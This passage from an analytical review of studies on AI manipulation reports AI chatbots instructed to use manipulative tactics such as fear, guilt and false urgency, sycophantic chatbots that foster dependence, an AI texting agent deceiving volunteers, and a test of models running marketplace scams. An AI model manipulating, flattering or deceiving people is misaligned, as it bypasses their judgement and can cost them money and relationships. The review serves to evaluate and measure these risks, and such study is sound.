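In one comparison, the cards did better than the AI. Among people whose first view of the supplements was neutral or already agreed with the side being promoted, the cards strengthened that view in 58% of cases, compared with 50% for the AI version that had a goal but no instructions to manipulate. Participants found the health chatbot repetitive and not very knowledgeable, possibly because its safety training made it stick to the information it had. The health cards also seem to have been unusually persuasive. They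 were written as reviews from other users, while the investment cards gave the views of analysts.

Akbulut and colleagues found large differences between India and the two Western countries, and recommended testing for manipulation wherever people will use a system. The advice is sensible, but the comparison between countries combined the AI groups with the card group, so it shows only that people in India responded differently overall, for example by committing money more often in the health and policy experiments. Showing that the AI had a larger effect on them would require comparing the AI groups with the card group within each country.

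### Trying and succeeding

A model's *propensity* to manipulate is how often it tries manipulative tactics, and its *efficacy* is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour as a result. A model can have high propensity and low efficacy, or the reverse. For example, one chatbot might repeatedly appeal to users' guilt without persuading anyone, while another might persuade someone with a single misleading remark.

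In the public policy experiment, Akbulut and colleagues measured both the AI's use of manipulative tactics and what participants did afterwards. They used a language model to search the AI's replies for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. The table compares the two measures.

| Public policy experiment | Told to manipulate | Given only the goal | Cards |
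|---|---|---|---|
| Replies containing a manipulative tactic | 30.3% | 8.8% | Not measured |
| People who agreed to sign a petition | 40.3% | 38.8% | 33.6% |
| People who agreed to donate | 14.7% | 14.6% | 12.1% |

Instructing the AI to use manipulative tactics more than tripled the share of its replies that contained them. But it raised the share of people who signed by only 1.5 percentage points and left donations almost unchanged, and chance could easily explain both differences. Both versions of the AI got more signatures than the cards, so talking with the AI made a difference even when it used few of these tactics. Neither version was clearly better than the cards at getting donations.

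The tactics may sometimes work. Across the policy, investment and health experiments, the researchers compared the two AI versions on 12 outcomes and found a clear difference on three. In all three, the version told to manipulate changed more beliefs. The largest gap was among people who first preferred the supplement that the AI opposed. About 55% of them switched when the AI was told to manipulate, compared with 41% when it had only the goal. None of the three differences extended to what people did. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy experiment, so we can't tell whether the gaps in the other two came from more frequent tactics, better ones or some other change in the conversation.

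Appeals to fear or guilt seem to have backfired, since conversations that included them tended to end with less change in the participant's views. Views tended to change more when the AI maligned some other group or cast doubt on people and institutions around the participant. These are correlations, and the causation could run in the opposite direction. A model may use guilt because the person is already resisting, in which case guilt would look ineffective even if it helped a little. The analysis also tested many combinations without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the correlations may be due to chance.

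The count of attempts is uncertain too. The language model used to detect tactics agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples. On a harder set of mostly borderline cases, it matched ordinary readers' labels only 57% of the time. People disagree about when vivid language becomes an appeal to fear, so the concept itself is probably part of the problem, and a better classifier would not fully solve it.

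The trial by Sabour and colleagues offers similar but weaker evidence. Giving the assistant a list of psychological tactics did not increase harmful choices, but the assistant without the list could still invent its own tactics. Both trials suggest that a hidden goal can account for much of an assistant's influence on people's choices. An assistant that always mentions one product's strengths and never its faults could change many purchases without making anyone feel guilty or afraid.

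A low count of attempts in a safety test therefore would not show that the system has little influence. Simulated users can also distort the count. When language models played the participants, 64.5% of the replies from the AI told to manipulate contained a manipulative tactic, about twice the share with real people. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), which tests whether language models will run an advance-payment scam on an online marketplace, also uses models on both sides of every conversation. Such a study can show whether a model will attempt fraud at scale, but not how many people would pay.

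Akbulut and colleagues count bypassing a person's judgement as a harm in itself, so failed attempts at manipulation matter too. Developers therefore have reason to measure attempts and successes separately.

### Flattery and misplaced trust

Flattery can influence people even when the system has no hidden aim. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) includes a live-chat experiment on how a sycophantic chatbot affects people's views of a conflict with someone else. The table shows the effect of sycophancy, in points on the study's rating scales, after adjusting for participants' attitudes to AI, personality and background.

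| Outcome | Effect of sycophancy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.06 | +0.81 to +1.30 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.51 | −0.78 to −0.25 |
| Intention to use the chatbot again | +0.51 | +0.26 to +0.76 |

Participants also rated the sycophantic replies as better and trusted the chatbot more. A person could therefore leave the conversation less willing to make up with a friend and more willing to use the same chatbot again.

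These outcomes are only what people said they would do. Someone who feels entirely in the right after a chat may still apologise later, and researchers cannot tell from a single conversation whether people come to depend on the chatbot. There is good evidence that flattery changes how people judge a conflict, but only indirect evidence that it damages their relationships.

Flattery also stood out in experiments on factual questions. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people to discuss questions about physics, probability and similar subjects with a chatbot. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers told the chatbot which one to argue for. In the first four conversations, the chatbot was always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time. The researchers used a fifth conversation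 to measure how much people relied on it.

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they adjusted well to the chatbot's accuracy. A chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. When they did not learn the answers, they could not tell the two chatbots apart. The one that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and the other 38%, which Jones and colleagues treat as equally persuasive.

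The 48% figure probably overstates how easily a chatbot could talk people out of firm beliefs. The questions were deliberately difficult, and the last question in each of the first two experiments was the one the participant felt least sure about. People who are mostly guessing have little reason to resist advice. It is also unclear whether flattery helped persuade people. It was the strategy most closely associated with success, but it was not randomly assigned, and the chatbot may have flattered people who were already changing their minds.

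The result about feedback is particularly relevant to fraud because victims often get no honest feedback until their money is gone, and some get false feedback. The former scam workers interviewed by Gressel and colleagues described showing victims small early profits on a fake investment platform, often letting them withdraw real money, before asking for larger sums. A victim who learns from experience as Jones and colleagues' participants did would then learn to trust the fraudster.

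In another experiment, participants followed an AI adviser 83% of the time and a human adviser 65%. This fits the finding that volunteers trusted the texting agent more than the humans it was compared with. But the human advisers were fellow participants, so the result is weak evidence of how an AI system would compare with a professional salesperson or an experienced fraudster.

### What ethics rules leave out

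Researchers may not take people's savings to test a scam, so none of these trials includes real losses. This probably makes the effects look larger than they would be for large sums. Someone who stakes a spare dollar after a pleasant chat may well ask a relative before transferring $15,000. The trials could also understate the effects, because a real fraudster can create much stronger emotions than an experiment. Sharon Brightwell's callers told her that her daughter had hit a pregnant woman with a car, and no ethics board would let researchers do that to a participant.

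These experiments also leave out fully deceived victims, because participants have to agree to take part. The older volunteers in California knew that they had joined a study about email, and they received several messages within a few days. Heiding and Lermen think this made them more cautious, so the 11% in that study may be too low. But taking part can also make people less cautious. A volunteer in a university study has good reason to assume that an app recommended during the study is safe, which would make both the 46% and the 18% in the texting experiment too high. The gap between those two figures would probably be less distorted, because volunteers could make the same assumption with either partner.

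The texting volunteers had also promised to chat every day for a week. Most people who receive a message from a stranger can ignore it, and many do, so 46% would be far too high as an estimate for everyone a scammer contacts.

Researchers also cannot keep up contact for months, partly because participants might become attached to someone who does not exist. A week-long experiment probably understates how much a victim would trust a partner after months of daily conversation, but it may overstate how well an AI agent can sustain the deception. During the seven days, the agent sometimes made obvious mistakes, such as forgetting a participant's name or introducing itself a second time, and people accepted its excuses. Over several months, they might become less forgiving, and their friends and family would have more time to become suspicious.

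Short trials of manipulation by the system have a similar problem. Ten turns with an assistant are enough to change which fitness tracker someone chooses, but not enough to make them dependent on the assistant, so little or no effect in a short trial is weak evidence that long use is safe.

Ethics rules also keep the people who may be most at risk out of these experiments. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone with a current physical or mental illness, and Gressel and colleagues screened for severe distress. Both precautions were right, but they mean the results probably understate the risk to people in a crisis. According to the interviews, scammers quickly drop targets who seem poor or sceptical and concentrate on those who seem lonely, trusting and well off. An average over healthy volunteers may therefore greatly underestimate the risk to the people a scammer chooses to spend a month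 on.
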